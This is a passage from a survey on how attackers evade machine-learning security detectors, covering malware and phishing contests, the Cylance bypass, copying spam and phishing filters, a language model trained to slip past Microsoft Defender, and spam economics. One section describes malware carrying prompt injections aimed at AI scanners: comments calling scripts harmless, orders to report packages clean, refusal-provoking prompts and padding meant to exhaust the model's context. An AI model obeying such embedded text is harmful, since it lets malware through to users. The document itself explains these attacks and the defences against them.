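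Kaspersky's *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* describes a more serious problem with the defence track. When the company's team tested the detectors on legitimate software such as Notepad, Paint and Windows system files, the detectors very often flagged it as malicious. The winning detector blocked most of the harmless files the team gave it. Kaspersky suspected that the contestants and the organisers had all used the public EMBER data, so the hidden test contained the kind of harmless files that the detectors had been trained on. The low evasion rates of 2021 are therefore weak evidence that anyone had built a detector that was both robust and usable.

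Kaspersky's team first tried a method from the research literature, training a substitute neural network on the EMBER data and using it to calculate which features to change. The changed files evaded the team's own models, but five of the six contest detectors caught them. Editing the files by hand, guided by a study of which features mattered, worked much better and would have earned about 180 points. But many of the riskier edits changed how the programs behaved, and the team finished sixth after the sandbox check.

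### One repair and the next attack

The 2021 contest also had a phishing track, partly because CUJO AI considered web pages easier to modify than programs (*MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, 2021). Contestants had to alter the source code of ten phishing pages, without visibly changing them, until each of seven detectors scored every page below 0.1. Four contestants succeeded with every page and every detector. The detectors examined the source code as it arrived, and the leading teams encoded the phishing content so that it appeared only when a browser opened the page.

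The organisers had expected this. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that they trained some of the next year's detectors on the structure a browser builds after interpreting the page, and that the earlier attempts then stopped working. They dropped the malware tracks that year.

*Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024) describes a contest entry against eight new detectors that the organisers had retrained on the previous year's submissions. The previous year's winning trick now earned only 20 of 80 points. It completely fooled two detectors and nearly fooled two more, but failed badly against the other four. The team then placed the phishing content on top of a harmless page, so the code contained both but visitors saw only the phishing content. With a university library's page underneath, they got past four detectors, including two that had resisted the old trick.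 With Pinterest's home page, they got 67 of the 80 scores below the detection threshold. Four of the ten pages no longer looked exactly like the originals, so the entry earned 46 points and came third.

The repair combined retraining with a new kind of feature, and these results don't show how much each contributed. Together they stopped most of an attack the organisers had already seen, but not a disguise that needed no script, which the team invented during the six-week contest. Gao and colleagues concluded that attackers needed only minor adjustments to evade retrained detectors.

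### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to evade CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. Skylight's researchers had found that the product was much more likely to rate a file as safe if it contained text from one particular game. Adding a list of such text to a malicious program usually got it through. According to Skylight's own summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

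This was a good word attack on program files, and it was particularly easy because the same list worked on most malware. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, put the success rate at about 85% and noted that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method. It also said that Cylance had made uncommon design choices so that the model could recognise approved software. Those choices were probably part of the cause. If so, an attempt to avoid false positives helped attackers evade the product.

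BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and it measured a 50% success rate in internal tests. Within three days it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and begun to prepare an update for customers' computers.

To repair the detector, Cylance added tampering checks to the software that reads files, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes went further than blocking Skylight's list. Choosing which features to remove required people to judge what an attacker could easily change, as does building a detector on conserved features.

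Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw, but the CERT Coordination Center disagreed. The center expected the update to stop the published list from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It had not tested this and was reasoning from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition. Later attacks on EMBER and MalConv support its view, although neither has the same design as Cylance's product. The center advised customers to add other layers of protection, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

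The case also undermined a promise Cylance had reportedly made to customers, that its model would need no retraining for a couple of years. Ashkenazy, one of the two researchers, described the promise in a press interview in the AI Incident Database. He expected the repair to require retraining that could be costly and complex. Cylance acknowledged in its response to the CERT Coordination Center that such models need periodic retraining.

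### Copies of Proofpoint's and Google's filters

Proofpoint's mail filter recorded its scores in a header that readers normally don't see, but some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with that header attached. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in a US government database of security flaws, states that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the scoring model on them, and use the copy to learn how to write messages that score well. The entry gives no success rate for such messages.

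Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw at 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The company said that the copied score was an intermediate result, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. With that engine, scores collected from many addresses would not describe any one recipient's filter. Graham had made the same argument for personal filters in 2002.

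Proofpoint recommended that customers have the product check that a recipient exists before passing a message on, so that no other server would send the message back. Customers could also turn off the header. Both changes cut off the attacker's feedback, as Barreno had recommended, but leave the model unchanged. The per-recipient engine was a real difference in design, but Proofpoint already had it. Frequent updates help only if they change the weights of the words the attacker relies on, and Proofpoint's response includes no measurement of how quickly a copy of the model would go out of date.

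An attacker doesn't even need feedback if the filter runs on the attacker's own computer. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which then had over a billion users. The filter was a logistic regression, like Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, with a slightly richer set of rules:

log-odds = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · Vᵢ₁ · Vᵢ₂ · …

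Each rule i has a weight Wᵢ and one to four features, such as a phrase on the page or a word in its address. Each feature's value V is between 0 and 1 and is 0 if the feature is absent, so a rule counts only when all its features are present. The weight W₁ applies to every page. Chrome converted the log-odds into a score from 0 to 1 and treated the page as suspicious at 0.5 or above.

Google had hashed the features, meaning it had converted each phrase into a string of characters that can't be converted back. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Liang and colleagues correctly guessed 801 of the 995 hashed features using ordinary text collections and lists of web addresses. This revealed every feature in 1,807 of the 2,130 rules, or 84.8%.

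They tested what they had learned on 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter. Adding an average of 2.2 structural features typical of legitimate pages was enough. Adding six phrases to one imitation of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, or from +6.6 to −1.0 in log-odds. Removing at most five incriminating features also worked for every page.

Chrome asked Google's servers to check a page only if the local filter found it suspicious. A page that passed the local filter therefore also avoided the more thorough check, unless it was already on a blacklist. Tests of OBELISK later showed the same problem in malware detection.

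Google's developers had argued that attacks on their server-side classifier would be limited or expensive, because a phisher could not disguise a page while keeping it useful and similar to the original. Liang and colleagues disagreed about filters on the user's computer, where an attacker could find out exactly which phrases to add and hide them by printing them in the background colour.

The researchers considered three fixes: using longer phrases that are harder to guess, keeping the filter's code secret, and making the code harder to read. All three hide the model without changing what it measures, and the researchers expected a determined attacker to overcome each one. They called protecting such filters an open problem. Ignoring invisible text would have stopped the easiest disguise, but attackers could still have removed incriminating words.

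### Kaspersky's attack on its own detector

In another article, *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*, Kaspersky attacked a neural network similar to one in its products. The company had trained it on about 300 million files and set the threshold to allow one false positive in 100,000 harmless files. At that setting, it detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection. The researchers then calculated what to add to the detected files to make them pass as harmless, without changing the original sections.

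| What the attacker added | Detected malware that then passed |
|---|---|
| Readable text and new sections, chosen for each file | about 89% |
| Readable text only | 80% |
| New sections only | about 73% |
| A few standard sections, each for a group of files | 25–30% |
| One standard section for every file | 17% |

The last row contrasts with the Cylance case, where one list defeated most detections. Kaspersky found no such universal addition for its sections, so an attacker would have to prepare a new disguise for most files. A program can do this, so the obstacle is smaller than it seems. Attackers without access to the network could also train a substitute on its verdicts, and the resulting disguises worked about as well. The researchers simplified how they calculated the features, so the percentages may not exactly match the results for working files.

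Training a second network on the scores of the first did not help as a defence, and neither did adding random sections and text to the training files. A third defence scored each file several times with parts of the network switched off at random, because altered files tended to get less consistent scores. It could catch half of the altered files, but it also flagged about 10% of the originals.

Kaspersky wrote that a monotone network would make the whole attack impracticable. The article includes no test of one, and Herzog and colleagues later showed how much detection such designs can lose. Kaspersky relied instead on other layers of its products, including behavioural detection and analysts who examine ambiguous files. The random additions were meant to remove the weakness through training, but they failed, probably because random content poorly imitates an attacker who chooses each addition.

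### A language model trained against Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product that companies install on employees' computers, examines files and monitors what programs do. In 2025 the security firm Outflank, which sells tools for authorised attacks on clients' systems, trained a small language model to write programs that could start malicious code without triggering an alert from the product. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) reports that just over 8% of the model's attempts succeeded.

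The model improved by trial and error, using the product's alerts as feedback. Its developer, Kyle Avery, supplied no evasive programs of his own and deliberately excluded the few he found from the training examples. Windows Central (2025) reports that the work took about three months and that training cost $1,500 to $1,600. The much larger general-purpose models that Outflank tested did worse.

Each attempt cost a fraction of a cent, so an attacker could make up for the 8% success rate by trying repeatedly. If eight attempts each had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 49%. Attempts by the same model are not really independent, but Outflank found that making eight of them improved the results substantially. An attacker also needs a copy of the product to test which attempt worked.

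The result covers only the first stage of an attack. A program that starts without an alert still has to steal or destroy something, which gives the product more behaviour to detect. Outflank did not report a fix by Microsoft. Outflank published the trained model, so Microsoft could have generated examples from it and retrained on them, but this would protect mainly against that version, because anyone with the same kind of training system could retrain the model against the updated product. Aviatrix describes an unidentified attacker who used AI coding tools in a similar cycle of tests against Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft products, though its summary gives no success rate.

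### Language models as malware analysts

Defenders also use language models, which can read a program's code, explain what it seems to do, and give a verdict, rather than compute a score from fixed features. Microsoft described one such system in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025). It takes a program apart with standard tools, uses a language model to choose what to examine next, and records the evidence so a person can check its conclusion.

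Microsoft reported two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flagged.

| Test files | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers from public collections | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 difficult files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test used files that Microsoft's other automated systems had not been able to classify and that were waiting for an expert. A "malicious" verdict was usually right, so the system could save experts some work, but it missed about three-quarters of the malware. Together, the three figures imply that more than half of the files were malicious, and that roughly half of the unflagged files were too, so an expert would still have had to examine the unflagged ones. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a current system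 may well detect more of the malware.

A 4% false positive rate would be far too high for ordinary files. Systems like this are more useful as a later layer that examines only the files that less compute-intensive detectors can't classify.

### Malware that addresses the AI reading it

A language model that analyses a file receives both the analyst's instructions and the file's contents as text. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, a weakness known as prompt injection. Conventional classifiers don't have this weakness because they don't follow instructions.

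Malware authors have been trying to exploit this since at least January 2025. Fetterman (2026) reviewed such attempts for Cisco's security research group, Talos, in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. He identified four malware families, with 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment addressed to AI systems, which calls the script harmless and misdescribes what it does. The comment has no effect when the script runs.

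Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four attackers. Those scripts were otherwise unrelated to FRUITSHELL, so people were evidently copying the comment. They may have done so without knowing whether it worked, since adding a comment takes almost no effort.

Attackers have also tried to make the model refuse to continue. Developers train language models to decline requests about subjects such as nuclear weapons, so an attacker can put such a request at the top of a malicious file, hoping the model will stop before it reaches the harmful code. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, reports this trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that the group uses to deliver other malware. The group was already trying to evade human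 analysts, and its malware had checked for their tools in other recent attacks.

The Hades campaign of 2026 combined several approaches in malicious packages on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. According to ESET's summary of reports by two security companies, Socket found fake system instructions and text on forbidden subjects placed before the malicious code, and StepSecurity found an instruction to ignore that code and report the package as clean. In a separate incident, an attacker filled a JavaScript package with one phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently so that an AI model would run out of room before it reached the malicious part.

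### Attempts and successes

These reports are good evidence that attackers expect AI to read their files, but much weaker evidence that the tricks work. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the Hades trick as a success in its headline, but the findings that ESET summarises concern what the packages contained and don't identify a scanner that passed a package because of the prompts. ESET itself called GuardBreaker an attempt.

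Talos has the best measurement of success. In Fetterman's account, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That rate covers only the best techniques under test conditions, not all 84 samples or attacks on real systems. It also doesn't mean that 35% of such malware would get through, because the files would still face signatures, ordinary classifiers and behavioural detection. A weakness that works a third of the time is still serious for a product that relies on the model's verdict alone.

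The trick also carries a risk for the attacker. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the text because it must be readable to influence the model. The text resembles a conserved feature, since an attacker who encrypts it also hides it from the model. "Always" is probably too strong, because the same request can be worded in countless ways and a search for known phrases will miss new ones. But legitimate programs rarely contain comments telling an AI system what verdict to give, so a defender who finds one can treat it as evidence against the file. Talos searches for such text to find new samples.

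Fetterman mainly recommends building the analysis system to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as instructions. This is hard because, according to ESET, current language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. Developers therefore also need protections outside the model. They can remove comments before the model reads the code, which would defeat GuardBreaker's trick, but an attacker could move the text into a part of the program that the model has to read.

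If a scanner passes every file that its model refuses to analyse, an attacker only has to provoke a refusal to get malware through. The scanner should instead send those files, and any that are too long for the model to read in full, to a sandbox or a human analyst. A sandbox is a particularly good second check because a comment that misleads the model has no effect when the program runs.

These rules don't require retraining on each new message. The developer has to expect attackers to try to give the model orders, make it refuse or exhaust it, and design the system so that none of these outcomes lets a file through. Attackers may then provoke refusals to overload the analysts, so each escalated file has to take little enough work that the analysts can keep up.

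## Field measurements: what attackers do and how defenders respond

Attackers in laboratory tests and contests usually try to beat one detector. Spammers and malware authors want money, and getting past a detector is only one part of earning it. Records from mail systems, security products, banks and botnets (networks of infected computers) show how they do this. These records omit attacks that nobody noticed, and many come from companies that sell protection.

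### How attackers get past working detectors

Many laboratory attacks compute gradients, using a model's internal weights to calculate which change would lower an item's score fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, for evidence that criminals do the same and found none. They then asked a security company for data from the deep-learning phishing detector it was using. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the detector's threshold that experts had to check them by hand.

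The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small part of the remainder and found tricks that were decades old. For example, a phisher can retype a company's logo in capitals and another font, so that visitors still recognise the brand but a program comparing images may not. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

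If most of the doubtful pages are just new, a defender can handle them by labelling them and retraining, without working out what the phisher was thinking. But the sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. The company would not have sent the experts a page that a skilled attacker had tuned until it looked clearly harmless to the detector. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker arrived at the disguise. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss whether real attackers compute gradients and admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

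*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns programs that watch network traffic for intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can instead make random changes and keep the best. The EvadeML program did much the same to PDF malware. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still search systematically.

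They may also have little reason to. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool to produce many varied attacks with no obvious mark in common takes more resources than calculating the disguise. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

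Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can be misleading. In the 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal whose pages stay online only briefly might well prefer the faster method. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

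Changes that help a phishing page evade a detector can also make it less convincing to victims. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some of the pages fooled most of the participants, but others were easy to spot. The easily spotted pages are evidence of the kind of loss that Dalvi and colleagues had built into their game, in which every change reduces the spammer's payoff.

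### Spam and malware made with language models

Rewording a message now takes very little effort. In 2025, Barracuda, which sells mail filters, and researchers at Columbia University estimated that language models had written 51% of the spam Barracuda's products detected that April. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, the estimate was only 14%. Both estimates depend on a second classifier designed to recognise machine-written text. They also cover only the spam that Barracuda caught, so they show that spammers use language models but not whether the models help them get past filters.

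The best recent count for malware comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) analysed 405 samples that involved AI in some way. Only 12 (3%) had turned up on customers' computers running the company's endpoint product, and its firewalls had also forwarded a small number for analysis. About 97% existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, and most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions.

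"Involved AI" covers code written by a language model, programs that call a model while running, and malware merely disguised as a well-known AI product. McBroom concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves, so existing behavioural detection still works. She also reports that the company's products blocked every sample directed at a customer.

The vendor has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its records can't fully test it, because they omit programs its products failed to recognise and because code written by a language model often shows no sign of its origin. The count is better evidence about public malware collections, where experiments far outnumber attacks. It doesn't contradict Outflank's result against Microsoft Defender, because Outflank deliberately trained its model to avoid behavioural alerts, and most of the samples in the count probably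 weren't designed to do that.

### The cycle of attack and response

People who run filters describe a contest in which each side keeps changing its methods. Zdziarski complained of this cat-and-mouse game in 2008, but by his account it began only after statistical filters had worked well for several years. Spammers then stopped adding random words or passages from books, which had mostly failed, and began attacking the parser, the part of the filter that splits a message into words.

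The parser was a better target than the part of the filter that learned, because its rules were fixed and identical in every copy of the product. A spammer could find a weakness by trial and error. Some spam arrived as pictures, or as letters drawn with punctuation marks, which left the filter no useful words to count. Zdziarski was not sure that spammers were attacking the parser on purpose.

He proposed a parser that learns. It would score each character by how often it occurred in informative words, and use the least informative characters as separators. Some of the resulting fragments made no sense to a person but were good evidence of spam, such as a piece of the word "High" that stayed the same across several disguised spellings. He gave examples but no error rates.

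Facebook had a more general account of the cycle. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described a system that made 25 billion checks a day on what users read and posted. They divided each attack into four phases:

1. Attack: spam or phishing messages spread unnoticed.
2. Detect: Facebook has noticed them but is still preparing its response.
3. Defence: the response is working, and the attacker doesn't know it yet.
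4. Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round.

The attacker has the advantage in the first two phases and Facebook in the last two. Faster retraining shortens the second phase but does not lengthen the last two. Facebook lengthened those by hiding its responses, for instance by letting a suspected phisher go on seeing messages that nobody else could see. It also preferred features that were hard to change, such as the network addresses that messages came from, to features of the text.

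In a hypothetical 24-hour cycle, the attacker has the advantage for ten hours, or 42% of the time. If hiding the response keeps the attacker unaware for an extra day, the cycle lasts 48 hours and the attacker's share drops to 21%, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

Facebook valued fast detection more than accuracy. Its system detected one phishing campaign in the eighth hour, by which time stolen accounts were already sending messages that captured more accounts. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. An e-mail provider might choose differently, since a lost business message can do more harm than a delayed post.

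In one campaign, phishers disguised their text much as the e-mail spammers in Fawcett's account had. Facebook responded with features based on users' spam reports, signs of disguised text, and network addresses. The address features forced the phishers to obtain botnets and networks of relay computers. That campaign ended, but similar ones continued. Malware on a victim's computer evaded the address check because its messages came from the same network address as the victim's. The most effective evidence against malware was spam reports from many of the victim's friends.

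Attackers then tried to manipulate the reports. Facebook gave more weight to people whose earlier reports had been reliable and limited how many reports counted. Gmail had the same problem. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Filter developers in the 2000s had doubted that poisoning would happen on this scale. Unlike the earlier dictionary attacks, these attempts were meant to get the attackers' own spam delivered.

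Google later switched Gmail to RETVec, a text model announced in 2023 that builds each word from its characters instead of looking it up in a fixed vocabulary. Google trained it to give a word and its misspelled or disguised versions similar numbers, so that a digit in place of a letter makes little difference. According to Google, the change raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the previous version and cut false positives by 19.4%. Unlike Zdziarski's parser, which was meant to learn from the mail itself, RETVec required developers to decide in advance which alterations a human reader would still understand and then train the model to handle them.

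### The layers around the classifier

Operators also rely on defences that never examine the wording of a message. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's later spam system as a series of layers that an attack must pass, each with its own mixture of machine learning and simpler methods. The first layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many test messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. A poster by Apruzzese and colleagues adds that the top layers can block most attacks and need not use machine learning.

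The final decision draws on several layers and may come after a delay, so a spammer who loses an account can't easily tell which action led to the loss. Most laboratory query attacks assume an immediate answer from a single classifier. Against a system like Facebook's, an attacker would get late and confusing answers, and the first layers might block the test account before it collected many. Limits on feedback and volume directly account for an attacker who experiments, even though they may be only a few fixed rules.

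Mail servers also use sender reputation, refusing messages from addresses on blacklists of recent spam senders. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this from inside Storm, a large spam botnet. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of those were already listed when they received their instructions, and half of the others were listed within an hour and a half of starting.

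At most mail domains, a computer delivered less spam after it appeared on the blacklist. Kanich and colleagues could not separate the blacklist's effect from that of filters learning to recognise the campaign. They also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

A blacklist is as reactive as narrow retraining, since it only records who has sent spam. But judging the sender as well as the text takes account of the attacker's options, because a spammer can reword a message for almost nothing but has to infect or rent another computer to get a new address. Kanich and colleagues trace the growth of large botnets partly to blacklists, so the defence raised spammers' costs but did not stop them from adapting.

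Email authentication is designed only for attackers who forge the sender's address. The receiving server checks whether the sending system has permission to send mail for the domain in that address. This stops simple forgery but doesn't show that the sender is honest. IRONSCALES's *Best of the Worst*, a blog post from a mail security vendor, describes phishers who passed the check by using compromised accounts, registering lookalike domains, or sending through legitimate services such as Amazon's. The post gives examples but doesn't report what share of phishing used these methods.

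Human analysts have the widest view of the attacker. Besides labelling doubtful items for retraining, they can notice something that no existing feature records and add a feature for it. At Facebook, developers could load new features and models into the running system without restarting it, which shortened the time between an analyst's discovery and a working defence. Stein and colleagues point out that this effort is limited, so refining the response to one attack leaves less time for the others.

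### What a spam campaign earned

How much all this helps a defender depends on how it affects the attacker's income. Until 2008 there were no good public figures on that income. Kanich and colleagues obtained some by running eight of the relay computers that passed orders from Storm's controllers to the machines sending spam. They altered the orders so that links in the messages led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, and counted the visitors. The copy of the online pharmacy recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

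| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 purchases over 26 days, one for every 12.4 million messages, would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $98 each. Storm's other campaigns, which tried to infect more computers, succeeded far more often per message. In the larger one, 316 people ran the program, or one for every 265,000 messages.

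The profit on a million messages is roughly

profit = 1,000,000 × p × s × v × k − c

where p is the share of messages that reach an inbox, s is the share of those that lead to a sale, v is the value of a sale, k is the spammer's share of it, and c is the cost of sending a million messages. Kanich and colleagues could not measure p for the whole campaign, because they didn't know what filter each recipient had. But p and s together come to 28 sales in 347.6 million messages. Multiplying by the average sale gives $7.86 in revenue per million messages. Spammers who advertised for a pharmacy typically kept 40–50% of each sale, so at 50% their share was $3.93.

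Hiring someone to send spam typically cost just under $80 per million messages. At $80, the whole campaign would have cost about $27,800 to send and earned the spammer about $1,370. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hiring a sender would have made sense only if the price were about 20 times lower. They suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paying only to develop and maintain the botnet.

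Better filtering lowers p but does not change c. The table shows the effect at the market price and at an invented cost of $2 per million for spammers who own a botnet.

| Spam reaching inboxes, compared with 2008 | Spammer's income per million | Profit if sending costs $80 | Profit if sending costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | $7.86 | −$72.14 | $5.86 |
| The same | $3.93 | −$76.07 | $1.93 |
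| Half as much | $1.96 | −$78.04 | −$0.04 |
| One-tenth as much | $0.39 | −$79.61 | −$1.61 |

A filter that improves from catching 99% of spam to 99.5% halves the amount that gets through. The user may hardly notice, but in the last column the spammer's profit disappears. An evasion trick that doubles the amount getting through triples the profit, assuming the additional recipients are as likely to buy as the existing ones.

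A spammer can also make up for a better filter by sending more messages, but only while each million messages still makes a profit. Kanich and colleagues wrote that filters had increased the volume of spam this way. A rise in spam volume is therefore poor evidence that filters are failing.

The benefit also depends on whose filter improves. Only 68 of every million pharmacy spam messages sent to test accounts at Gmail reached the inbox, compared with 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through 1,310 per million. Yet across all addresses, the site received about 30 visits per million messages. If every recipient had been as well protected as a Gmail user, nearly half of those who got the message in their inbox would have had to click on it to produce that many visits. Many of the visitors must therefore have had weaker filters or opened their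 spam folders, so further improvement at the best providers would barely have reduced this campaign's income.

All of these estimates depend on 28 sales, and the same campaign could easily have produced 20 or 38 by chance. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns or using them to rank mail services. They thought they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the pharmacy's revenue at around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign ran. That is substantial, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that one security expert had suggested.

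### Takedowns and replacement costs

Defenders can also try to disconnect the servers that spammers use. In November 2008 internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose machines controlled several large botnets. By most estimates at the time, the world's spam fell by about two-thirds almost at once. Spam returned to its earlier level about four months later, after botnet operators had found other hosts and built new networks.

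A campaign against sellers of fake Twitter accounts lost its effect faster. Researchers spent about $5,000 on roughly 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers, then trained classifiers to recognise accounts that a seller had registered from the same template. The classifiers were more than 99.9% precise. Immediately after Twitter used the results to suspend accounts in bulk, 90% of newly purchased accounts were already suspended on delivery. But the sellers changed how they registered accounts, and two weeks later the figure was 50%.

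In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and traced the companies that registered the domain names, the computers that hosted the sites, the banks that took the payments and the suppliers that shipped the goods. They also placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and received bank details for 76.

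Spammers could easily replace their domain registrars and hosting providers, though both had at first looked like promising targets for defenders. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, there were about 900 accredited registrars to choose from, and spammers had quickly got round earlier action against individual registrars. Hosting was even easier to replace, because thousands of providers and millions of infected computers were available.

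The 76 purchases, however, went through only 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, weighted by spam volume. Most banks did not want these sellers as customers. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and banks that accepted the risk held back part of the seller's revenue in case buyers demanded refunds. When the researchers placed further orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

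The bank account resembles a conserved feature. Spammers could change a campaign's wording, sending computer and website, but to sell to ordinary Western customers they needed someone to process card payments. Retraining a mail filter on every spam message ever sent would not reveal this weak point, because the bank's name does not appear in the message, so Levchenko and colleagues had to buy something to find it.

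They proposed that banks in the customers' countries refuse certain payments to the few banks known to serve these sellers. A few test purchases could update the list of sellers' banks faster than sellers could open accounts. They expected political resistance and doubted that persuading the sellers' banks would be quick or easy, partly because the sales might be legal where those banks were.

### What happened when payment was cut off

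In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods. Later that year, owners of well-known brands began to make test purchases, identify the seller's bank and complain through the card companies, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs, 25 for medicines and 15 for software, whose advertisers included spammers. They attempted 676 orders over about two years, and 429 succeeded.

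In all but a few cases, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. But accounts also closed for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what sellers did after losing an account that had drawn a complaint with what they did after losing one that had not.

| Seller and reason | Accounts lost | Next sale through the same bank | Next sale through another bank | No further successful sale |
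|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. Moving was expensive because a seller could lose sales while looking for a new account and might forfeit the money the old bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. But medicine sellers were no more likely to stop selling after a complaint than after losing an account for another reason. The complaint groups had only 32 and 16 accounts, so the percentages are rough.

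Software sellers suffered much more. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to one large software company, which persistently complained about every program and then about each new account, so any bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble. In November 2011, one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for this software. A week later, someone posted that all the programs had closed, though a few survived.

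This was not a controlled experiment. A Latvian bank used by several software sellers collapsed at about the same time, and Visa's new rules affected everyone. The researchers' later orders may also have failed because sellers had learned to recognise them. McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much less spam people received.

The surviving sellers adapted, as spammers had adapted to filters. Two software sellers dropped the products of the company that was complaining, which left it with no grounds for complaint, and went on selling other companies' software. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions. Others hid what they sold from the card companies. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 almost 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took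 payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Banks often close such accounts as soon as they discover the deception, so the new arrangements were less reliable than the old ones.

Sellers also began trying to detect the test purchasers. They telephoned new customers, refused cards from certain banks, and asked for copies of identity documents or prescriptions. Like mail providers, they then had to deal with false positives, because real customers found the checks intrusive and cancelled their orders. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through after a pharmacy demanded photo identification. Selling only to existing customers was safer, but it gave up the new customers that spam was meant to bring in.

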